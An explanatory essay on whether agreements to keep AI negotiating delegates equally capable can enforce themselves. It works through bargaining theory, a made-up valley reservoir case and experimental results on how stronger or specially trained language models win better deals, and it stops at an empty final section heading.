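# Secretly strengthened AI delegates and whether agreements on equal capability can enforce themselves

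## What a capability-parity arrangement among AI delegates is

A capability-parity arrangement is an agreement among people who negotiate through AI systems to keep those systems equally capable. Each system acts as the delegate of one person or group, and the agreement fixes which model it runs on, what instructions and tools it has, and how much computing it may use. The agreement is meant to keep the outcome from depending on who bought the better negotiator. It is vulnerable to cheating because a delegate's capability is hard to see from outside, and anyone might gain by secretly improving their own.

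In an invented case, three hundred households in a valley share a reservoir whose sluices are opened and closed by an automated system. The households have to agree on the system's objective, which sets how much weight it gives to orchards, vegetable fields, drinking water, trout and the risk of flooding downstream. Nobody has time for talks among three hundred parties, so each household briefs an AI delegate, and the delegates bargain over the objective for a weekend. Everyone has agreed to use the same model, with the same tools and computing budget. Then an orchard owner notices that for a small fee she could swap in a newer model, or let hers rehearse the talks a few thousand times beforehand. The other households would see only the messages her delegate sends. She also realizes that any of them could be considering the same thing.

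The orchard owner is a *principal*, the person or group that a delegate represents. The *baseline* is the model, instructions, tools and computing budget that the households agreed on. She is tempted by *private augmentation*, which means strengthening a delegate beyond the baseline without telling the other parties. The secrecy is part of the definition. If the households all voted to move to the newer model, they would have a new baseline and nobody would have broken the agreement.

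### Where the idea of bargaining delegates comes from

The idea began in moral philosophy as a way for one person to decide what to do when she finds several moral theories plausible and they disagree. Nick Bostrom (2009) sketched a Parliamentary Model, which he described as a kind of metaphor. The theories send delegates to an imaginary parliament, and the person does what the parliament decides. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) turned the sketch into a proposal. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, meaning the probability she gives to its being right. The delegates bargain, trade votes across questions, propose compromises and then vote. Under the voting rule that Newberry and Ord prefer, an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, so even a small faction is worth bargaining with.

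In their example, a diner named Kira has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates represent the view that only human welfare counts, and they want the pie. Ten represent the view that the welfare of all animals counts, including clams, and they accept only the curry. The other fifty oppose the pie for various reasons. Newberry and Ord think the curry would most plausibly win, because no delegate strongly objects to it, while the pie and the linguine both have determined opponents.

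A theory's influence in this parliament depends on how many delegates it has. The model doesn't allow for some delegates arguing better than others, and it doesn't need to, because the parliament is imaginary and a philosopher can give its members whatever properties are convenient. Newberry and Ord, for example, openly stipulate that the delegates believe a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. If the delegates are real software representing households, nobody can stipulate their properties, so people have to arrange for them to be equally skilled.

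Whether a language model can stand in for a particular person is a separate, empirical question. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They used records of 1,662 discussions in which three to five people in the United Kingdom wrote opinions on a political question, criticised a consensus statement drafted by a mediating AI, and then saw a revision. The researchers trained models to write a participant's criticism in that participant's place, and compared the resulting revisions. When models without this training wrote the criticism, the final statement suited the participants markedly less well, while the trained models caused little or no loss.

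That is encouraging but narrow. Another model estimated how well each statement suited people, without anyone asking them. The stand-ins wrote criticisms but never bargained with each other, and Jarrett and colleagues meant them to simulate group decisions, not to replace accountable people in real ones.

Jarrett and colleagues also use a different standard for a good representative than a bargainer would. They treat a stand-in as equivalent to a person if it leads to the same expected payoffs as the person's own participation would have. A delegate that wins the orchard owner more water than she could have won herself fails that test, even though she would be delighted with the result. Perfectly faithful copies would also reproduce every difference in skill among the principals, so parity is a requirement beyond faithful representation.

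### How delegates can be unequal

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the differences, sorting them by availability, quality and quantity. Availability means whether someone has a delegate at all. Access to a model isn't enough for a working agent, because somebody also has to supply the software that lets the model plan, remember and act.

Quality is the broadest category. Sharp and colleagues include the underlying model's knowledge and reasoning, its speed, its reliability, the tools and data it can reach, and its disposition, meaning how an agent tends to behave. An aggressive manner may help an agent that negotiates deals but harm one that answers customers' complaints. "The same model for everyone" would therefore be a poor definition of the valley's baseline, since two copies of one model can bargain quite differently if one has orders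 to hold out until the last hour.

Quantity is the number of agents a party can deploy. A household might send a single delegate to the talks, as agreed, and keep fifty more at home working through the other side's likely replies, so the baseline has to include a computing budget. Sharp and colleagues point out that the dimensions can also compound, with many good agents having a far greater advantage over one poor agent than numbers or quality alone would give them.

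Unequal capability is a particular problem for delegate bargaining, because the method is appealing for producing results that reflect what the principals want. There is already some evidence that stronger agents get better deals from weaker ones. If the orchard owner's delegate is the strongest in the valley, the sluices will end up serving orchards more than the households' wishes would justify, and anyone reading the record will see only that every delegate agreed.

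Sharp and colleagues discuss a remedy that resembles parity, "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a minimum level of AI assistance. A parity arrangement also sets a maximum, which is the part a principal has reason to break. They also warn that capping the power of agents could hold back innovation. That worry seems weaker for a cap that covers one negotiation among people who consented to it, though some of it would remain if such caps became common.

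### What the delegates divide

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if the talks fail. The *surplus* is the total the parties gain by agreeing. A small example includes only two of the households, the orchard owner and one vegetable grower, with values in thousands of euros a season. If the two can't agree, a default release schedule applies, which is worth 20 to the orchard owner and 40 to the grower. The best joint schedule is worth 150 in total, which they can divide however they like by paying each other. The surplus is therefore 150 − (20 + 40) = 90.

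In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave what is still the standard answer to how two such parties should settle. In the restatement by Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, a bargaining problem consists of the set of payoff pairs that the two could reach by agreeing, together with the status quo point. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

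maximise (v₁ − d₁) × (v₂ − d₂), with v₁ > d₁ and v₂ > d₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the parties' payoffs under the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs without one. In the example, the product is (v₁ − 20) × (v₂ − 40), where v₁ and v₂ add up to 150. It is largest when each side gains 45, which leaves the orchard owner with 65 and the grower with 85. Gains of 50 and 40 would divide the same surplus, but their product is 2,000, compared with 2,025 for equal gains. With three hundred households, the expression has three hundred factors.

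The solution depends only on the possible agreements and the disagreement point, not on bargaining skill, so it is a natural benchmark for what evenly matched delegates ought to reach. Economists who want to include skill often use a variant with exponents on the two gains. The exponents add up to one, and a larger exponent means more bargaining power. Suppose secret improvements raised the orchard owner's exponent from 0.5 to 0.6, an invented figure. Her gain would rise from 45 to 54 and the grower's would fall to 36. This transfer of 9 is *g*, the amount a lone augmenter takes from the other side in one negotiation. The cost of the improvements is *k*.

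Equal capability doesn't guarantee equal outcomes. In the example, evenly matched delegates left the orchard owner with 65 and the grower with 85, because the grower had more to fall back on. If the orchard owner drills a well that raises her fallback from 20 to 40, and we ignore the cost of the well, the surplus shrinks to 70, each side gains 35, and both finish on 75, even though her delegate hasn't changed. She could also have reached 75 without the well by secretly giving her delegate an exponent of about 0.61, so someone who saw only the final figure couldn't tell whether she had cheated.

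Principals also differ in ways that a baseline doesn't address. Sharp and colleagues note that people with identical agents can get quite different results, depending on their hardware and their skill at using the agents. A grower who briefs her delegate carefully will probably do better than a neighbour who types two lines. A parity arrangement gives people equal means of bargaining, but it doesn't remedy fallbacks that some people think are unjust.

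### What "self-enforcing" means

An agreement is self-enforcing, roughly, if people keep it because none of them gains by breaking it. Agreements can be self-enforcing for quite different reasons.

In the simplest case, the agreement is a Nash equilibrium of a single encounter, meaning that no party does better by breaking it as long as everyone else keeps to it. Driving on the agreed side of the road is an example. Parity would also be an equilibrium if augmentation cost more than it gained (*k* > *g*), and the parties would not have to monitor each other.

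An agreement to play an equilibrium does not necessarily enforce itself. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using a game that Charness (2000) later tested in the laboratory in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. Two players each choose A or B. If both choose B, each gets 9; if both choose A, each gets 7. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Both choosing B is an equilibrium and the best result for both. But a player who secretly means to choose A also wants the other to choose B, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. She will therefore promise B whatever she intends. Aumann concluded that an agreement to play B "conveys no information about what the players will do". Without that information, choosing B is risky, because it is the better choice only for a player who is more than seven-eighths sure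 that the other will choose B.

Other economists suspected that talk would work anyway, and Charness found that it often does. His subjects were mostly students in Barcelona, and one player in each pair could send a written statement of intent before both chose. In games of Aumann's type, senders promised B 315 times, and both players then chose it in 282 of those cases. Without messages, players chose B 29% to 40% of the time. He then ran the same procedure with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 pairs, and both players cooperated in one of them.

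So promises can help people reach an equilibrium they already have reason to want, but they seem to do very little where people gain by cheating. When Charness made senders choose their move before writing their message, behaviour came closer to Aumann's prediction. This is awkward for parity, because a principal normally sets up her delegate before she gives her assurances.

An agreement that would fail in a single encounter may survive if the parties expect to deal with each other again. According to *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980), a party stops cooperating if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of the gains from carrying on. No outsider rules on violations or imposes penalties. Aumann's Nobel lecture claims more broadly that the theory of repeated games can explain trust, loyalty and even altruism among players who care only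 about their own payoffs. The valley households will meet again next season, so the threat to end the arrangement has some force. But in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987), the injured party ends the agreement after discovering the violation, and a household that secretly strengthens its delegate is trying to prevent that discovery.

Other agreements hold only because of added checks and penalties, such as an inspector who may examine any delegate, or a deposit that a cheat forfeits. Telser would not call these self-enforcing, since an outsider does the judging. They can still be called self-enforcing in a wider sense if the checks count as part of the game, and the chance of being caught and the penalty are together large enough that no party gains by cheating. That depends on how well the checks work. If the inspector misses most augmented delegates, the orchard owner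 has roughly the same incentive to cheat as she had without inspections, because she still stands to win 9 and runs only a small risk of losing her deposit.

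## How much a stronger delegate gains, and whether the loser notices

The orchard owner's *g* of 9 is invented. Since 2025, several groups have measured real values by having language models of different strength bargain with each other and comparing the deals. Most report prices, so getting *g* from their results takes some arithmetic.

### A market with real goods

The experiment closest to real delegation is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then traded on the company's messaging platform. Nobody could intervene once trading began, and the agents didn't check deals with their owners. In the market whose deals were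 honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods, including a snowboard and ping-pong balls, and handed them over.

Three other copies of the market ran at the same time, purely for research. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this. Because the models were assigned at random and the same people offered the same goods in every market, better goods or shrewder owners are unlikely to explain the differences in results.

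Participants closed 2.07 more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each roughly an eighth of the mean price of about $20. The same buyer paid $38 for the same broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own trading partners, so the price effects may be overstated if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

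Only some of this belongs in *g*. When a seller gets an extra $2.68 for an item, the buyer pays it. An extra deal may be one that nobody else would have made, so it took nothing from the other participants, or it may be one that somebody's weaker agent missed. The published figures don't separate these two kinds of deal.

The bargaining instructions people gave their agents made surprisingly little difference. One participant wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another didn't want his colleagues to think of him as a haggler. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. After allowing for this, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on selling prices, the chance of a sale, or what buyers paid.

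Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, also found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books, and the researchers re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. But Anthropic acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform, so it would be rash to leave instructions out of a baseline.

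*Project Deal* was a pilot with volunteers from one company, which also makes the agents. The stakes were small and nobody was under pressure to beat anyone. It's hard to say which way this biases the result. Tougher opponents might exploit a weak agent more thoroughly, but people with more at stake would probably set firmer limits.

### What weaker buyers and sellers lose

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated larger purchases. They collected real retail prices for 100 electronic devices, vehicles and properties, and had GPT-4o estimate what each had cost the seller. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent also knew the cost. Nine models, from the old GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, negotiated with one another as both buyer and seller over 50 of the products, with five different budgets and at most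 30 rounds. The study mainly measured the discount from the retail price, but it also compared sellers' total profits, since a seller who holds out for high prices may close few deals.

The test of unequal strength used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and covered 39 cases that every pairing had settled. Two copies of R1 agreed on an average discount of 6.1%. When GPT-3.5 bought from R1, the discount shrank to 3.0%, and the buyer's average payment rose by about 2%. When GPT-3.5 sold to R1, the discount grew to 17.4%, and the average payment fell by 14%. Alibaba's two small Qwen models cost their principals 1% to 2% as buyers and 7% to 8% as sellers.

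The 14% is the fall in the price paid, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary of the research, calls it lost profit, and Zhu and colleagues use similar language. Profit falls by a larger proportion because the cost of the goods stays the same. A seller who paid 80 for something and would have sold it for 100 makes 6 instead of 20 if the price drops by 14%. The averages are also above $1.2 million a sale, so the properties in the sample largely determine them.

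The seller's model made much more difference than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model moved it by as much as 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. Some of this difference probably comes from the set-up. The bargaining starts from a known retail price, and two strong agents end up only 6% below it, so a weak buyer who gets no discount has lost about 6%, while a weak seller can give away the whole margin. In *Project Deal*, where goods had no official price, the seller's and buyer's advantages were almost equal. The valley's households have no retail price to start from either, so there is no obvious reason to expect only one side to be vulnerable.

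### When strength enlarges the total

Haggling over a price only divides a fixed sum. The valley's delegates also have to work out a good release schedule, and two weak delegates could agree on one that wastes water. A stronger delegate might therefore increase the surplus as well as take a larger share of it.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this with a supply contract. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), but the seller doesn't. They bargain over the quantity and the total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't reach a deal. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is the predicted behavior of two negotiators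 who always choose their best available move and draw correct inferences from each other's offers.

In that equilibrium the parties realise nearly all of the surplus, after 1.25 rounds on average. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the strongest tier realised 98.9% of the surplus, the middle tier 96.4% and the weakest 91.0%. The weakest models more often failed to agree or settled on a poor quantity. In 19.2% of their agreements, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money, which never happened with the strongest models.

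The strongest models also took the longest, at 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest. When Liang and Xu penalized delay, the advantage disappeared, and all three tiers ended up between 65% and 68%. So capability adds to the total mainly when delay does little harm, as seems to be the case in a weekend's talks over a whole season's water.

One part of the study comes close to measuring private augmentation directly. Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles, and also ran each against itself. These are the average profits in dollars, before any charge for delay:

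| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 777 | 655 | 1,432 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 931 | 562 | 1,493 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 680 | 824 | 1,504 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 926 | 607 | 1,534 |

Suppose the agreed baseline is GPT-5-mini and the seller secretly switches to GPT-5.2. The seller gains 154, with 93 taken from the buyer and 61 from a better contract. If the buyer switches instead, she gains 169, with 97 taken from the seller and 72 from a better contract. On these figures, *g* is a little under 7% of what the two baseline delegates would have earned together, and the victim loses 12% to 14% of their own profit. Each row averages 240 negotiations, so the split between the two sources is approximate, but the gain from a better contract is clearly not negligible.

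This complicates the case for parity, because holding everyone to a weak baseline loses some of the surplus. An augmenter could in principle compensate the victim and still come out ahead, but a secret augmenter won't. The parties could openly raise the baseline instead, but that can also leave one side worse off. When both sides move from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, the total surplus rises by about 100, but the buyer ends up 48 worse off. A buyer who knew this might well vote against the upgrade, even though both delegates would still be equally capable.

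General capability also doesn't reliably predict who wins when the models come from different companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other two flagships, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and GPT-5.2 kept 43%. An arrangement that allowed each household "any flagship model" would leave some of them at a disadvantage, and the orchard owner might gain by switching to a model that is not generally considered stronger.

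Patience had the largest effect on the division, ahead of the model. Patience here means the cost of delay, which the researchers wrote into each agent's instructions and disclosed to both sides. It accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the design could explain. Telling an agent the cost of delay evidently has a large effect, even though *Project Deal* found that telling an agent to be aggressive did little.

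Tests with newer models also show large differences. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) set 13 models against the same simulated counterparts. When the tested model was selling and made the first offer, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro closed in about two rounds with a surplus score of 0.55. Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model GLM 5.1 took between four and five rounds and scored at least 0.75. Similarly, Liang and Xu found that GPT-5.2 held out longer as a seller than GPT-5-mini and earned more as a result.

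### Advantages that agents fail to use

There is also evidence that an apparent advantage, such as knowing the other side's priorities, can give a delegate no benefit. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the purchase of a car, with ten terms to settle, including price, colour and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some trials the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked summary of what the other side wanted.

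Scores ran from 0, where an agent might as well walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. Without the summaries, sellers averaged 0.45 and buyers 0.65. When only the seller had a summary, the seller's average fell to 0.40 and the buyer's rose to 0.72. With 100 trials in each condition, the seller's fall could be chance, but the buyer's rise probably isn't. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the other side's priorities, but they tended to concede on those points without asking for enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Making the agents spell out a trade before each offer didn't solve the problem.

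So if the orchard owner gave her delegate her neighbours' private briefings, she might gain nothing, or even lose. But Cosentino and colleagues always used the same model on both sides, so their result doesn't count against the finding that stronger models beat weaker ones.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly in *LLM Rationalis?* that models' ability to negotiate "does not improve with better models". They had four small OpenAI models bargain with copies of themselves over a house worth at least $225,000 to the seller and at most $235,000 to the buyer. People in the same situation had typically settled at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus.

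The evidence for that claim is weak. All four models were small, released in 2024 and 2025, and bargained against copies of themselves. Any improvement helped both sides, so the results can't show who would win an unequal match. The experiments that paired different models found clear gaps.

Shah and colleagues are more convincing on leverage. They rewrote the instructions so that one side had good alternatives or was in a hurry. When GPT-4.1-nano also had details of the house, it reached the seller's maximum of $235,000 both when the seller was under no pressure and when the seller was desperate to sell during a recession. Liang and Xu found a similar but milder effect. The models gave an impatient buyer 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium.

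This is a problem for the benchmark that evenly matched delegates are supposed to reach. Under Nash's solution the orchard owner gained from drilling a well, but delegates that ignore fallbacks would give her little or nothing for it. Even with equally capable delegates, the division would depend on how the agreed model tends to bargain.

### How large *g* is likely to be

The supply-contract figures are the best available guide to *g*, because both parties' profits are known and neither gets anything without a deal. In those figures, *g* is around 7% of the surplus for one step up within a single company's model range. The invented 9 out of 90, or 10%, is a little higher but not unreasonable.

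A small difference in price can be a large share of the surplus. Suppose the owner of a lamp would sell it for as little as $15 and a buyer would pay up to $25. The surplus is $10, and the $2.68 advantage that an Opus seller had in *Project Deal* would be more than a quarter of it. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true surplus in those trades, but it suggests that *g* could be well above 7% when the gap between the models is wide.

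The gain could also be close to zero, or negative, if the delegate can't turn the improvement into better offers. All of these estimates compare one model with another, so they don't show whether extra training or computation would do as much for a given model. The models measured here will also be replaced by others with different gaps between them.

### Why a victim's complaint is a poor alarm

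If losers could tell that they had lost unfairly, a parity arrangement might need little other monitoring. *Project Deal* found little sign that they can. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

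Anthropic also asked people to rank their overall results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. That doesn't prove that people noticed no difference, because with so few participants only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant by the usual standard, and the survey could have missed a mild preference for Opus. But being able to compare four markets gave these people a great advantage over a real victim, such as a household in the valley that will see only one agreement.

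Ordinary variation between deals makes the loss even harder to notice. In the supply contracts, a GPT-5-mini buyer's share of the surplus fell from 42% to 35% when the seller's model was upgraded. Among the mid-tier models that Liang and Xu tested, the buyer's share had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, partly because the negotiating conditions varied. A principal could not detect a 7-point loss from a single deal. An auditor who could compare many deals would have a better chance, but a principal usually sees only her own.

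A disappointed principal also has other, innocent explanations for a bad result. In Anthropic's book market, an agent briefed in a five-minute chat ranked pairs of books the same way as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An owner who got a dull book could reasonably blame the briefing. Weak agents also make unforced mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen model in their main comparison exceeded its buyer's budget about 12% of the time. People notice such mistakes, so complaints may well depend more on a delegate's blunders than on cheating.

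With three hundred households, each one's loss may also be too small to pursue. If the orchard owner took her 9 (€9,000) evenly from the other 299, each would lose about €30 over the season. Even a household that suspected her would have little reason to pay for an investigation.

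## Ways to strengthen a delegate privately, and what they cost

Most of the gains measured so far came from replacing one model with another. The orchard owner could also keep the agreed model and rewrite its instructions, train it further, let it compute more before each offer, or give it information and advice that the other delegates lack. A baseline that rules out one of these methods can easily allow the others.

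### Instructions

Instructions are the text a principal gives her delegate before the talks. Changing them takes little more than time. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, suggests that instructions can matter a great deal. Each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for an AI agent buying a used Toyota and another for an agent selling it. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal would create a $4,000 surplus. Participants could test their playbooks in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and they earned a larger bonus if their agents won more of the surplus.

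Everyone had the same goal, so differences in taste should not have affected the results, yet outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same sale with each other. Participants' personal characteristics, which the agents never saw, explained about 17% of the variation. A numerical representation of the text, apparently of the playbooks, explained 63%. Imas and colleagues call the skill behind this "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's objective effectively. Households with identical models would therefore get unequal results even if nobody cheated.

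*Project Deal* found no significant effect of aggressive instructions, but this may be compatible with the Toyota result. Participants in *Project Deal* mostly had wishes to convey, such as what to buy and at what price. Those in the Toyota experiment had none, so their playbooks differed only in bargaining technique. It's harder to explain why Imas and colleagues found that better models made "not much of a difference", when stronger models clearly won in other experiments. Perhaps haggling over a single price in a known range gives a stronger model little advantage.

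A principal can't simply copy a winning style, though. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single way of negotiating is best against every opponent. For any fixed delegate, one can construct an opponent who agrees only after hearing the message that this delegate is least likely to send. Such an opponent is contrived, but the paper also tested agents with seven styles, including cunning, desperate, fair-minded and tit-for-tat, and none did best against all the others.

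### Fine-tuning on economic rewards

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a narrow task, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its responses. One fine-tuning method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, suits bargaining over a price because a program can calculate a score from the outcome, so nobody has to judge the conversation.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this method to train a buyer. They started with one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which has 30 billion weights, and had it negotiate for 802 products with real Amazon prices. Another copy of the model played the seller. The buyer had a secret budget, the seller had a secret cost, and each could send up to six messages. At every turn the buyer wrote some private reasoning, a message to the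 seller and a formal move, such as an offer of $35. When the negotiation ended, a program calculated the buyer's reward. If the budget exceeded the cost and the two made a deal, the reward was:

reward = (budget − price) / (budget − cost)

A buyer scored 1 for paying only the seller's cost, and 0 for paying its whole budget or failing to agree. An offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a score of −1. The program also prevented the seller from selling at a loss, so that the buyer couldn't learn to profit from the seller's mistakes.

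In each round of training, the buyer negotiated eight times for each of 64 products. The training algorithm compared the eight attempts at each product and adjusted the buyer's weights to make the moves in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Sixty rounds came to about 30,000 negotiations.

The researchers trained the buyer without examples of good bargaining. In the first dozen rounds of training, its opening offers fell sharply, and they soon became so low that many talks failed. Between rounds 20 and 30, the buyer became more willing to compromise. Its opening offers then fell again, but it still closed about 90% of deals, which the researchers attribute to better persuasion. In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that had cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and then offered the full $56. The trained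 model opened at $10, moved to $25 and settled at $30, which gave it 79% of the surplus.

On 128 products that the buyer hadn't seen in training, it did far better than much larger general models:

| Buyer's model | Deals reached | Buyer's share of surplus in those deals | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion weights, trained | 92% | 84% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92% | 44% | 0.40 |
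| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion weights | 91% | 37% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion weights, untrained | 73% | 24% | 0.01 |

These figures also roughly show the seller's loss. If failed talks count as zero, the seller kept about 56% of the available surplus against the untrained buyer and about 15% against the trained one. That puts *g* at around 41% of the surplus, compared with 7% for a step up within OpenAI's range. But the test favoured the trained buyer, which faced the same model it had practised on. The untrained buyer was also unusually bad, exceeding its own budget in a tenth of the negotiations.

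A fairer test is to face GPT-5.4 as an unfamiliar seller. The trained buyer's average reward was 0.41 in this test, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer earned 0.18. The published figures aren't fully consistent, because they give the same number for the average reward and for the share in completed deals, which would be right only if every negotiation had ended in a deal. The deal rates are still informative, with the trained buyer reaching a deal in 75% of negotiations and GPT-5.4 in 91%. Because more negotiations failed with the trained buyer, the seller lost more than the buyer gained. A hard-trained delegate in the valley could also leave everyone with the default schedule more often.

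The trained buyer also did much worse against a stubborn seller. When Liu, Chen and colleagues told the original seller to refuse almost every offer, the buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.12. Some of that fall may come from failed talks, which hurt the seller too. GPT-5.4 earned almost nothing against the same seller.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller to negotiate with three buyers at once in private conversations. It could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it had to find out who could pay most without talking to everyone at length. The trained seller's average reward was 0.58, and it made 99.5% of its deals with the buyer who had the largest budget. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning scored 0.12 and made 38% of its deals with that buyer, although it contacted nearly all the buyers.

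The gap narrowed when the researchers changed the market to have five buyers, a different spread of budgets and no control over opening offers. The trained seller scored 0.54 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.40. The trained seller closed 71% of deals, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1, but earned much more on each. Part of its earlier lead probably came from a pattern it could learn in training, where one of the three buyers could always pay at least the list price. An orchard owner who trains her delegate on imagined neighbours should expect an advantage closer to the smaller one.

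She might also end up with a worse delegate. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first learned to imitate sample negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. They then practised against a fixed frontier model by reinforcement learning, which restored the deal rate but eroded the gain in surplus. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from accepting a bad deal. A delegate can do well on both measures, though. In their tournament of five frontier models, the best performer had both the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. It opened far from its limit and then conceded enough to close the deal.

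Money is probably less of an obstacle to this kind of training than defining the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained their buyer on Tinker, a rented service. They report no price, but their message limits imply that the practice negotiations generated at most about 110 million tokens (words or parts of words). As for the reward, a program can easily score the purchase of cologne, but the orchard owner would need a formula for what every possible release schedule is worth to her. She would also need believable opponents to practise on.

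### More computation before each offer

A delegate with unchanged weights may bargain better if it does more work before it replies. The simplest way is to let it reason longer, but this doesn't reliably help. In the Amazon tests, GPT-5.4 scored 0.40 with high reasoning and 0.35 without, mostly because it closed more deals. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b scored slightly lower with reasoning than without.

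Liu, Wang and colleagues use the extra computation to simulate the opponent. Their method adapts fictitious play, an old idea in game theory in which a player assumes that the opponent will go on behaving as it has on average so far, and chooses the best reply to that. Before each message, the system does the following:

1. A second model reads the record of earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves, and prepares to imitate it.
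2. The delegate thinks of several strategies, five by default, and drafts a message for each.
3. For each draft, the delegate and the imitation play out the rest of the negotiation, and the system notes the delegate's payoff.
4. The delegate sends the draft that led to the highest payoff.

When the real opponent answers, the process starts again. If the opponent's response is uncertain under the imitation, the imitation defaults to a response that favours the delegate, which makes the delegate more likely to try things it hasn't tried before.

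The researchers tested this in repeated sales of an item that cost the seller $43 and was worth $63 to the buyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by about 12 points with four drafts and 13 with ten. Across two roles, Claude Sonnet 4 gained about 3 points, and a Qwen3 model gained 10 as a buyer and 19 as a seller. The unit isn't stated but is presumably percentage points of the surplus, and the margins of error are wide. Turning on the models' own extended reasoning did less well in each of these comparisons and sometimes made results worse.

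With four drafts, Gemini used about 11 times as many tokens as usual, and with ten it used about 29 times as many, for almost the same gain. Fine-tuning is mostly a one-off expense, but these extra tokens are needed in every negotiation. The method adds little delay, because the simulations can run at the same time. It also needs a record of earlier dealings, which the valley's households would have after their first season.

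The method can also increase what two agents gain together. In a second game, in which the agents exchanged resources they valued differently, the total gain was highest when both used it. The households might therefore reasonably decide to allow simulation for everyone.

### Information, tools and advice

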